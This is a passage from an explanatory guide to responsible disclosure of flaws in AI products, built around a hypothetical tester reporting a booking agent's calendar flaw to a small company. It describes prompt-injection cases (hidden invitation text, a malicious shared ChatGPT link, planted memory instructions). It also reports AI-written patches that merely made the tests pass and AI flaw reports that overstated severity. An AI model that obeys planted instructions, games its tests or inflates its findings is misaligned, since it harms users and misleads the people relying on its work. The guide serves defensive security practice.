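A letter works for one founder, but other recipients want the same facts in a fixed format. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms require 4 to 20 answers, and the longest has 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Recipients told the researchers they need to know whether a reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask this on their forms.

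FLARE-AI is the researchers' own open-source form, which they designed after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the site stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. There are up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter can download the result as a machine-readable file, which the site doesn't store, or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

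The form's core questions, like the letter to Sam, cover who is writing, which system has the flaw, what happened and when, and what harm it could do. The optional fields cover steps to reproduce, evidence and plans for publication. The form also has fields for details that the letter leaves out, such as the model's version. Outsiders often don't know the version, so red-teamers in the consultation asked for an "unknown" option. The letter includes a stopgap and a lasting repair, but the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print has no entry for either. That report describes a method for extracting part of a model's internal weights, and its readers would be specialists who can work out the repair themselves.

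The form is most useful when one flaw affects many products. Wu and colleagues had 67 makers to tell, and a flaw in a popular model or chatbot plug-in may concern even more companies. Reporting the booking company's missing check to a long list of recipients, which could include public incident databases, would only let more people know about an unfixed flaw. Reis could still download the file and attach it to a message to the national centre, while Sam gets the letter.

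It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or repaired. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which helped to remove confusing questions, but Longpre and colleagues leave the comparison with existing forms to future work. They also acknowledge that smaller developers may struggle to adopt machine-readable reports. A company without an address for security reports is unlikely to build software to process them.

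### When a report becomes pressure

Some people tell small companies they have found a "critical vulnerability" and ask what the company pays for such reports. Security staff call these messages "beg bounties". The founder can't judge what the information is worth without seeing it, and many of the flaws turn out to be trivial. After several of these messages, a founder may well delete the next one, even if it comes from Reis.

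If the company has a bug bounty, a tester can ask for the advertised reward. If it doesn't, the tester should send everything the company needs to fix the flaw before mentioning money. After the fix, they can ask whether the company gives rewards, but must accept a no. Making the details or the tester's silence depend on payment may be extortion, and it certainly falls outside the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research. Paying for silence can also be dangerous for the company. Uber's former security chief was convicted of obstruction for covering up a 2016 breach, which included paying the hackers to keep quiet.

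Proposing a publication date puts some pressure on a company too, but the pressure is legitimate if money can't change the date. Founders may not see at first how this differs from blackmail. Eurostar accused the researchers who reported its chatbot's flaws of blackmail, according to Hackread. Ruling out payment in the first message gives the founder less reason to suspect the tester's motives, and gives the tester a written record to cite if accused later.

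An offer of paid help is harder to judge. Suppose Reis worked for a company that sells security testing, and the report to Sam ended with a price for a full assessment. Sam would be negotiating with someone who knows how to open every calendar and has set the date for making the flaw public. Even if Reis intended no threat, Sam could hardly treat the offer as an ordinary price quote.

### Should security firms do both?

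Several of the tests come from firms that sell security. Brandel's blog post about the Y Combinator agents recommends particular commercial products to prevent such flaws and invites readers to book a demonstration of Casco's services. Wiz's report on leaked credentials also ends by offering a demonstration.

The case for allowing this is mostly practical. Careful testing takes skilled people and expensive tools, and hardly anyone else will pay to examine a start-up with five employees. Security vendors do the work for the publicity, and the affected companies get the report free. Wiz's deep search found leaks that routine scans tend to miss. A firm with a reputation to protect also has more to lose from mishandling data than an anonymous bounty hunter does. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that security teams who dismiss vendors' disclosures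 as hype can miss valuable information and leave themselves unprepared.

The first objection is that a firm gains from a dramatic result, so it has a reason to choose famous targets, go further than it needs to prove the flaw and describe the most alarming thing an attacker could have done. It may also favor a remedy it sells over a free one that works as well. The booking company could add its missing check with a few lines of code, but a founder who knows nothing about security might buy a monitoring service instead.

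If warnings often lead to sales calls, founders learn to ignore warnings, which also hurts other researchers. This might explain part of the silence that Wiz met, but nobody seems to have tested it. The German experiment compared legal researchers, computer scientists and a private citizen as senders, none of whom had anything to sell. An experiment with a security firm as the sender would be easy to run and quite valuable.

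On balance, it seems better for these firms to keep testing, because the flaws exist no matter who finds them and few small companies could afford the work. But they should keep sales separate from reporting. A firm can say in its first message that it sells security testing, that the report is free and complete, and that it will not offer the company any services until the flaw is fixed. If Sam asks for paid help anyway, the firm should refer him to competitors for the repair. It would lose a little business, but it could still publish the finding and advertise to everyone else.

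## When should a flaw be made public?

For a hosted AI product, the best time to publish a flaw is usually a few days after the company has fixed it and the tester has confirmed the repair. One change on the server protects every customer, so a longer wait gains little. The timing is harder to choose when no repair comes. Reis's report to the booking company proposed publication 90 days later, on 1 February 2027, which may be too late if Sam never answers and the calendars stay open.

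### Never, after a fix, after a deadline or at once

Some organisations prefer not to publish a flaw unless the product's maker agrees. Attackers can learn where to look from a published flaw, and customers gain little from reading about it after it has been fixed. OpenAI comes close to this position for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes the approach as "discreet by default", with no fixed timeline and publication normally only after the maker consents. But OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maker can't be reached or fails to act. Without such exceptions, a company could keep any flaw secret by ignoring the report.

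Waiting for a fix before publishing a flaw protects customers before attackers learn how it works, and gives the company a reason to cooperate. It also lets a company delay publication by doing nothing. Under this rule, Wu and colleagues could not have published their paper on email agents when they did, because the flaws were still unfixed.

With a deadline, the company no longer decides whether a flaw is made public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, the people who discover them often feel they must go public themselves to force a repair. A standing deadline is also less personal, since a small company has little reason to feel threatened by a rule that Apple has to meet too. The drawback is that some flaws become public before they are fixed.

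The argument for publishing immediately is that customers are at risk now and attackers may already know about the flaw. A physiotherapist who hears about the calendar flaw can disconnect the calendar the same day. This argument is strong when someone is exploiting the flaw or it can't be repaired, but weak when the company could fix it in an afternoon.

For most flaws in live products, it seems best to publish after the fix and keep a deadline in reserve.

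### How long the usual embargoes last

CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an established standard. It has considered shorter periods, but thinks 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that cutting it wouldn't realistically help.

The 90-day norm is best known from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021, a company had 90 days to release a repair. If it met the deadline, Project Zero kept the details private for another 30 days so that users could install the update. That rule ended on 13 November 2026. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now sets a fixed day for publishing the details, regardless of when or whether the company releases a repair. The period is currently 90 days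 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. KIberblick's *Project Zero kürzt Fristen auf bis zu 30 Tage* (2026) points out that the period does not depend on the severity of the flaw.

| Company releases the repair | Publication under the old rule | Now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
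| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Project Zero's current rule delays publication when a company repairs its product quickly, though the company can ask for an earlier date. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero publishes after seven days. It can postpone publication to prevent widespread harm, but has made only five exceptions in 12 years.

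Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cuts its window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for all others. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the shorter deadlines also apply to the maintainers of open-source software. Many of those maintainers are volunteers with even less time for security than Sam has.

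### Have AI attackers made 90 days too long?

Project Zero changed its rule because of AI. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that language models help attackers find flaws faster, so someone else is more likely to discover the same flaw during an embargo. The models also help attackers work out a flaw from its fix, so quickly that it is reasonable to assume no delay. The old 30 days of silence therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also changed the rule because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can't negotiate a date for each one.

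To see how much rediscovery matters, suppose somebody else has a constant small chance p of finding the flaw each day. The chance that they find it within T days is 1 − (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.2%, the chance is 6% after 30 days and 16% after 90. If AI tools raise p to 2%, it rises to 45% after 30 days and 84% after 90. Both values of p are invented, and the real value surely differs a lot between a simple missing check and a chain of four bugs.

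This is a good argument for faster repair, but a weaker one for faster publication. Publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker at once, so a shorter deadline helps customers only if it makes companies repair sooner. Some critics of the 90-day deadline are really asking for faster repair. OODA Loop's *the 90 day disclosure policy is dead* quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand, who wants companies to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and patch it immediately. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, presents an article that calls for investment in automated repair.

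Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of all websites, support arguments both for publishing quickly and for waiting. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently discovered both. Rediscovery is therefore a realistic fear. But work on a repair and on protections for the websites took about two months, and a strict 30-day rule would have cut that time in half. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the companies involved almost kept the flaws quiet until the patches were ready, but that the process broke down at the moment of release. Many websites went offline before the release to be safe.

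OpenAI has turned this experience into a plan for critical flaws in widely used software, especially those that AI finds. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a repair. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting providers, get a head start.
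3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the repair is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if the details leak, if a public patch reveals the flaw or if a stalled repair puts users at greater risk. The plan doesn't fix the length of the embargo, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers for advice on that. It has also asked how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, which is difficult because each additional organisation told early could leak the details.

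The booking company needs very little of this plan. Nobody else distributes its agent, so Sam can repair the server without waiting for a hosting provider or a government. The plan would suit a flaw in a chatbot plug-in that thousands of websites have installed.

### When one repair protects everyone

Silvanovich calls the time between the release of a fix and a user installing it the "patch gap". A hosted product has almost no patch gap, because customers get the fixed version the next time they open the page. The old 30 days of silence after a fix would therefore serve no purpose for a hosted product.

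A report to OpenAI in October 2026 shows how short an embargo can be. The security firm Parameter found that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of anyone who opened the link while logged in. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) traces the flaw to a combination of two harmless-looking features, one that drew graphs with a software library called MathLive and another that showed small web pages in a sealed-off frame. MathLive accepted messages without checking who had sent them, so a page in the frame could use it to escape. The code could then read private chats that the victim had never shared. Parameter tested the attack between separate accounts, not on real users, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026).

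KIberblick's *ChatGPT* (2026) gives the dates:

| October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 | Parameter finds the weakness in MathLive's messages |
| 18 | Parameter reports the attack through OpenAI's bug bounty |
| 21 | OpenAI reproduces it and raises its priority to the highest level |
| 22–23 | OpenAI repairs one of two versions of the ChatGPT website and blocks part of the attack |
| 26 | OpenAI finishes repairing both versions, closes the report and pays $5,000 |
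| 28 | Parameter publishes |

The embargo lasted ten days. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule it would have lasted until 2 December, and under a 90-day rule until 16 January 2027. The extra weeks would not have helped ChatGPT's users, who had no update to install. But publishing on 23 October would have been a mistake, because one version of the website was still vulnerable. A tester should wait until the repair covers every version, then try the attack again before publishing.

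The case for speed is weaker when a flaw comes from a shared component. OpenAI's repair protected ChatGPT, but other websites may use MathLive too, and their owners have to check their own pages. The component's maker should also get a report and some time to act on it before the flaw is made public.

A repair also doesn't undo earlier damage. If a stranger read a practice's calendar in October, they still have the clients' names after the flaw is fixed in November. An agent with a memory may also keep an attacker's instruction after the repair. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested simulated agents that stored a planted instruction in one session and, in many cases, acted on it in a later one. Customers can't look for such damage unless someone tells them about the flaw, so a repair without publication leaves them worse off than it seems.

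### Flaws that no repair will remove

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has separate rules for problems that a developer can fix and problems that it probably can't. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) defines a security vulnerability as a problem that people widely agree is undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first. If the public can already use the system, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days, unless the two sides agree on a longer period and the developer is making a good-faith effort.

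Transluce's policy classifies most problems with a model's behaviour as behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation, and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer would probably make it during an embargo, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. If a chatbot flatters its users into bad decisions and nobody knows how to stop it, an embargo only withholds information that could help those users choose a better product.

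The booking agent has one problem of each kind. The calendar tool's missing check meets all three conditions. The rented model's tendency to follow planted text is undesirable and useful to attackers, but nobody has a complete fix. Reis should therefore keep the calendar flaw private until Sam repairs it, but could say publicly at any time that agents built on this model may follow instructions hidden in an invitation. The categories sometimes overlap. Transluce counts the most severe safeguard failures, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request, as security vulnerabilities, although these can be hard to fix completely.

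The policy follows AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. This lets a developer know before an evaluation starts how the evaluator will handle what it finds.

Transluce also lists exceptions. It may hold back details that would mainly help attackers, such as how to get dangerous information about weapons from a model whose makers can't fix it. It may keep some test prompts secret so that it can check later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only the published examples. And it may give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

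That last exception is understandable, since warning such a company may bring a lawsuit. But Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause at only about one AI vendor in five, so the exception could cover most of the market. A company like Sam's is more likely to lack a policy out of ignorance than hostility, and the practices' clients would suffer for it, so Reis should give notice anyway.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needs its own kind of disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". This includes bias and bad advice, which the usual definition of a software vulnerability leaves out.

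Their proposal deals mainly with how to decide whether a report is valid. A model is expected to make some mistakes, so one spam email that gets past a filter proves nothing, while an easy recipe for getting any email past it does. Between those extremes, a company can dismiss a valid report by insisting that its error rate is normal, and a critic can make a sound product look terrible with a few chosen examples. Cattell and colleagues suggest four remedies:

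- The developer writes down what the model is for and what it is not for, as a standard for judging reports.
- That description grows to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee.
- An automated process helps people to reproduce and submit a problem.
- An independent panel settles disputes.

The second remedy matters because without it a developer could define its product so narrowly that nothing counts as a flaw. The panel would fill a gap in Transluce's policy, under which the evaluator alone decides whether to give notice. It is less clear who would pay a panel to hear a dispute about a five-person company's booking agent.

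### If the company never answers

Suppose Sam doesn't reply to the message of 3 November. Reis could proceed like this:

| Week | What Reis does | What Reis reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 3 November | Sends Sam the first message, reports to the national cybersecurity centre, and phones Sam on Thursday | The harm to Sam, everything to the centre |
| 2, from 10 November | Sends a reminder with the full report, by email to Sam's company address and by tracked letter | Everything to Sam, including the temporary fix and the new dates |
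| 3, from 17 November | Asks the centre or CERT/CC to contact the company | Everything to the intermediary, with a list of the attempts so far |
| 4, from 24 November | Waits for the intermediary | Nothing new |
| 5, from 1 December | Repeats the test once with the two trial accounts and sends Sam a final notice | The dates of the next two steps |
| 6, from 8 December | Warns the practices | The harm and how to stop it |
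| 7, from 15 December | Publishes a short notice | The company's name, the harm, the protective step and the dates of the reports |

Reis can't fairly start the countdown to publication until Sam has everything needed to fix the flaw, so Reis sends the full report in the second week even though nobody has replied. The reminder also replaces the publication date of 1 February. Reis had proposed that date assuming Sam would be working on a repair, and Sam never agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a company's failure to respond among the reasons to publish early.

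Some testers publish much sooner. The security firm RCE Security goes public if a company hasn't answered within 14 days. Its *Disclosure Policy* explains that in 95% of the firm's earlier attempts, a company that stayed silent that long was unlikely to respond at all. Two weeks might be fair if Sam had a security team. But Sam may have taken the first message for a scam, and a letter or a call from an official body can still convince Sam that it was real.

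The intermediary, CERT/CC, may decline to help. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or it lacks the resources. If it accepts, its 45-day countdown to publication starts when it first tries to reach the company. An attempt on 17 November would put publication on 1 January, so Reis and CERT/CC would have to agree on one date. Reis should also ask the national centre before publishing anything, because a tester who relied on the Belgian protection would need the centre's consent.

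By the sixth week the practices' need to know outweighs the benefit of waiting. The warning could read:

> Strangers may be able to see your clients' names and appointment times through your booking page. I told the company on 3 November and have had no answer. You can stop this today by removing the booking service's access in your calendar provider's settings. That won't delete anything the company has already stored, so you may also want to ask what it keeps. I'm not selling anything, and I have also reported this to the national cybersecurity centre.

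The warning will leak, so the public notice should follow within a week, or the same day if somebody posts the warning online. If Reis sees signs that someone is already exploiting the flaw, the warning and the notice should go out immediately.

The notice leaves out the steps, the wording of the messages, the place where the practice's ID appears and the screenshot. Omitting these details protects the practices less than Reis might hope. CERT/CC advises researchers "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can find it. An attacker who reads that one practice's clients can see another's appointments practically knows what to try. The notice is worth publishing only because it also gives customers something to do. The private warning goes out first so that fewer calendars are still connected when the notice is published.

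If Sam never repairs the tool, Reis should never publish the method. When people install software themselves, technical details can help them block an attack. But only the company can change the server this tool runs on, so the details would help only attackers.

### Naming the company

A company's name is useful to its customers and the method is useful to other developers, but an attacker wants both. Until the flaw is fixed, Reis should give the name and withhold the method if customers can protect themselves. If they can't, a description of the general mistake, without the name, will at least help other developers check their own products. After the repair, Reis can publish both the name and the method. A small company might reasonably ask to stay anonymous then, and Reis could agree if no customer's data got out.

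A report that doesn't name the affected company is hard to use or check. mdpsec's *One Public Share Link Unlocks Full Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI chat product of an unnamed major American news publication. One shared link let any stranger read, alter and delete every conversation the user who created it had ever had with the AI. Readers of that publication can't tell that the report concerns them.

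Software flaws usually also get a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same one. Cattell and colleagues note that such numbers are rare for hosted services, where users can't see which version they have and nobody can reproduce the problem after the repair. Flaws in hosted services can still get numbers, however. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* covers security flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour. If a company doesn't assign numbers itself, CERT/CC can assign one if it coordinates the case and the flaw is eligible.

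Some security firms use their own numbers instead, as Tenable did for a ChatGPT flaw that let text on a web page plant instructions in a user's saved memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* includes a dated timeline and records that no solution was in place yet. A number would make little difference to Sam's customers, who have no version to look up, but later reports about the same flaw could cite it.

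### Checking a claim that the company was told

Readers usually have only the researcher's word that a company heard about a flaw before the public did, and that word is sometimes wrong. In an earlier version of a paper on agents' memories, Leong stated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before release. Leong withdrew the statement in the current version, with the explanation "No disclosure was made". Leong deserves credit for the correction, but readers could not have spotted the error from the original sentence.

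A useful claim gives the date of the report, the channel, the company's response and any case number. Confirmation from the company is better. Several press articles may be no more reliable than one blog post, because they may all repeat it. The published accounts of the ChatGPT case, for example, rely heavily on Parameter's description.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports that are still under embargo, with the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw. One entry shows a report to Apple about part of macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. This works for Apple because its products are so large that the entry barely narrows an attacker's search. An entry for a company whose only product is a booking agent would show them almost exactly where to look.

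Reis could use an older method, which a commenter described in an online discussion of Project Zero's 2025 announcement, *Policy and Disclosure*. The researcher computes a hash of the report, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and posts only the hash. Once the report is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted. The commenter's example also names the product, which Reis should leave out. A hash doesn't prove that Reis sent the report to anyone, but the receipt for the tracked letter and the national centre's case number can help prove it.

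Proving that a company was notified of a flaw also does not prove that the flaw exists. In May 2025, a researcher who uses the name requilence told OpenAI that ChatGPT seemed to be leaking other people's data. After receiving an automatic acknowledgement and sending a reminder that went unanswered, requilence published a warning on 15 July, 47 days after the report. OpenAI then explained that the model had received an empty input and made the text up. requilence (2025) apologised and wrote, "I mistook the hallucination for a leak of someone else's data". A quicker answer from OpenAI would probably have prevented the mistake, as would a test with known data, because a model is very unlikely to invent the exact fictitious appointment that Reis typed into the second calendar.

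## What should a small company do when a report arrives?

Suppose Sam reads Reis's first message at lunchtime on Tuesday 3 November and asks for the full report. Nobody at the booking company has handled such a report before. Most of the work over the next three days is ordinary, but the order matters, because fixing the problem too quickly can destroy the evidence Sam needs to decide whom the company must notify.

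### Tuesday: check, save, switch off

Sam should start by checking that the test took place. Reis named two trial practices and a time, so the check takes about five minutes. If the company's records show an account called Redtest A and a chat from its page at 09:14 UTC, the sender has at least used the product as the message describes.

Before changing anything, Sam should copy the server logs and the current code of the calendar tool to a place the agent can't reach. Hosting services often delete logs after a few weeks, and restarting a server can erase the logs stored on it.

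Sam can then try to reproduce the flaw with two new trial practices. Reis's attack worked in four tries out of ten. If each of Sam's tries has the same 40% chance, three tries will all fail 22% of the time (0.6³), but ten will all fail less than 1% of the time. Sam can find out faster whether the check is missing by leaving out the model and sending the calendar tool a single request for the second practice's calendar, as if it came from the first practice's page.

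If this takes more than an hour, Sam should switch off the tool anyway. The practices would lose an afternoon of automatic bookings if the report is wrong, but leaving a real flaw in place would let strangers see their clients' names. Sam may be able to restore part of the service with a narrower version of the tool. The agent only needs to know which hours are free, so the server can remove the names before it passes a calendar to the model. The practices can confirm each booking by hand until Sam has checked the tools that change appointments.

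Sam should answer Reis the same afternoon, even if the answer only says that Sam has switched off the tool, is checking the logs and will write again on Wednesday evening. Reis then has no reason to contact anyone else about an unanswered report.

### Wednesday: search the logs, then repair

The company should search its logs for every request in which the model named a different practice from the one whose page the client was using. It can check the search against Reis's test, which should turn up as at least four such requests from Redtest A. If the search finds fewer, either the search is wrong or the logs don't record enough.

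A clean result covers only the period in the logs. If the tool went live in March and the host keeps logs for 30 days, the logs cover about an eighth of the time the calendars were open. Sam can then tell the practices that the logs show no misuse in the last month, but can't rule out that someone else got in earlier.

The repair is a few lines of code, and Sam may well ask an AI model to write it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated real flaws and found that few of the patches closed every known way in without breaking anything else. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the cause. Newer models are available and Sam's flaw is much simpler, so the odds are probably better. But an AI-written patch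 could easily stop the agent from reading another practice's calendar and still let it cancel appointments there, which Reis didn't test. Sam should list every tool that accepts a practice's ID, try the same attack on each, and then ask Reis to repeat the original test.

### Thursday: whom to tell

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. A flaw that nobody has used doesn't meet that definition. Reis saw only an invented appointment, which isn't personal data, so whether there was a breach depends on whether the logs show that anyone else used the flaw to access personal data.

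If a stranger did read real calendars, the law gives Sam's booking company and the practices different duties. The company holds clients' details on the practices' behalf, which probably makes it a "processor". A processor must tell the affected practices without undue delay. Each practice, as the "controller", must then notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the practice must also tell its clients. A physiotherapy appointment reveals something about a person's health, so the practices should not assume that the risk is low.

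European regulators' guidelines treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. An email from an unknown researcher therefore doesn't normally start the 72-hour deadline, which begins when the company confirms the breach in its logs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so a founder should check which rule applies when a report arrives.

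Even if the law doesn't require notice, it seems better to tell the practices about the flaw after the repair, because they gave the company access to their calendars and will read about the flaw when Reis publishes it. Sam should also check the company's insurance, because policies that cover security incidents often require prompt notice.

### Is one look at a real record a breach?

Reis's test would have been harder to classify if the calendar had contained a real client. Even with good intentions, the researcher would then have been an outsider who saw personal data without permission because a security check was missing, which closely fits the GDPR's wording.

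HackerOne's view is that clear authorisation may distinguish research from a reportable breach, because many privacy laws treat authorised and unauthorised activity differently. In an older version of its guidance, HackerOne also warned that unauthorised activity may contribute to a regulator's finding of a breach. Neither version cites a law or decision that settles the matter, and HackerOne earns its money from companies that invite such research. Sam's authorisation also wouldn't count as authorisation from the practices, which control the data.

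The safest course is probably to treat the researcher's access as a breach and then assess the risk. If a researcher gave a real name, saw one appointment, kept no copy and reported it the same day, a practice could reasonably conclude that the client faces little risk. It then wouldn't have to notify the authority, but the GDPR would still require it to keep an internal record of the breach and its reasoning. That conclusion would be very hard to defend if the researcher had downloaded 5,000 appointments to make the report more convincing.

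### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends largely on how customers get it. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidance, software that runs entirely on a remote server and that people use through a browser is not in itself covered.

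| How customers use the AI product | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Through a web page only, like the booking agent | Generally not |
| Through an app they install on a phone or computer | Yes, including the maker's own server if the app needs it |
| As a commercial chatbot plug-in that a business installs on its website | Probably |
| Through a device, such as a voice assistant in a smart speaker | Yes, including the remote service that the device's maker built for it |

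Sam's company would therefore come under the Act if it released a phone app for booking. The calendar tool's missing check would then count as a flaw in the product, even though it is on the server. The rented model would probably not be covered, because the Act excludes cloud services that others design and develop under their own responsibility. A separate EU law, NIS2, covers hosted services, but it generally applies only to cloud companies that are medium-sized or larger. Sam's company is probably outside both laws for now because it has only a web page and five employees, and the GDPR is its main concern.

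A company that the Act does cover must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single online platform. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the owner's permission. Severe incidents include those that damage a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The company must also tell affected users, and if it delays, the national response team may tell them instead.

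Reis's test would not count as active exploitation, because Reis is not a malicious actor. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, a company doesn't use this channel for a flaw it patches before anyone exploits it. If Sam's log search found a thief, the 24 hours would begin. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) says the duty covers older products, even those the company no longer supports, and suggests considering a voluntary report when an event is hard to classify.

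The Act requires national response teams to run a helpdesk, particularly for small companies. Notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, and micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not the 72-hour one.

### When an AI wrote the report

The next report Sam receives may come from somebody who asked an AI to find flaws in a hundred products and emailed every company involved. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google had frozen its bounty for open-source software amid complaints about poorly researched AI reports.

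But many AI-assisted reports are now good. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a change from "mostly slop" to high-quality reports, though Anthropic has a model to promote. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) that valid AI vulnerability reports had risen 222% and that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026. The 222% seems to refer to flaws in AI products, whether people or AI found them. Sprague considers AI less reliable at finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse.

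Large bug bounty platforms can use AI to sort reports, but a five-person company that runs a booking service can't easily do the same. HackenProof, one of these platforms, handles 70% of submissions without a human, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026).

Finding flaws has also become much faster than repairing them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 217 flaws in the ledger marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers as of 2 November 2026. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched by the same date. Maintainers had therefore fixed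 about 4% of the reported flaws by the first count and 12% by the second.

VulnCheck also divides the 217 by all 37,966 findings, which gives under 1%. That is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had yet told them about most of those findings. Many of the reports were also recent. The ledger listed about 2,300 reported flaws in early September and about 5,080 in November, so more than half had been listed for under two months. Some of those reports may be older, because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

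The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If a well-funded laboratory's reports can overstate severity this much, Sam shouldn't stop all other work just because a stranger's email calls a flaw critical.

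### Telling a real report from a bad one

Ganglani (2026), in *Detect AI bug bounty reports [2026] Rubric + Gates*, recommends asking for details that make a claim reproducible. This is a better way to sort reports than trying to detect AI writing, since a careful researcher may use AI to write up a real flaw. Because Sam's product is hosted, the company can also check a reported chat against its server log, which would have no matching entry for a chat that an AI invented.

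| What the message contains | What Sam should do |
|---|---|
| A trial account and a time that match the logs | Try to reproduce the flaw the same day |
| Precise steps, but no trace in the logs | Try them once on trial accounts, and ask which account the sender used and when |
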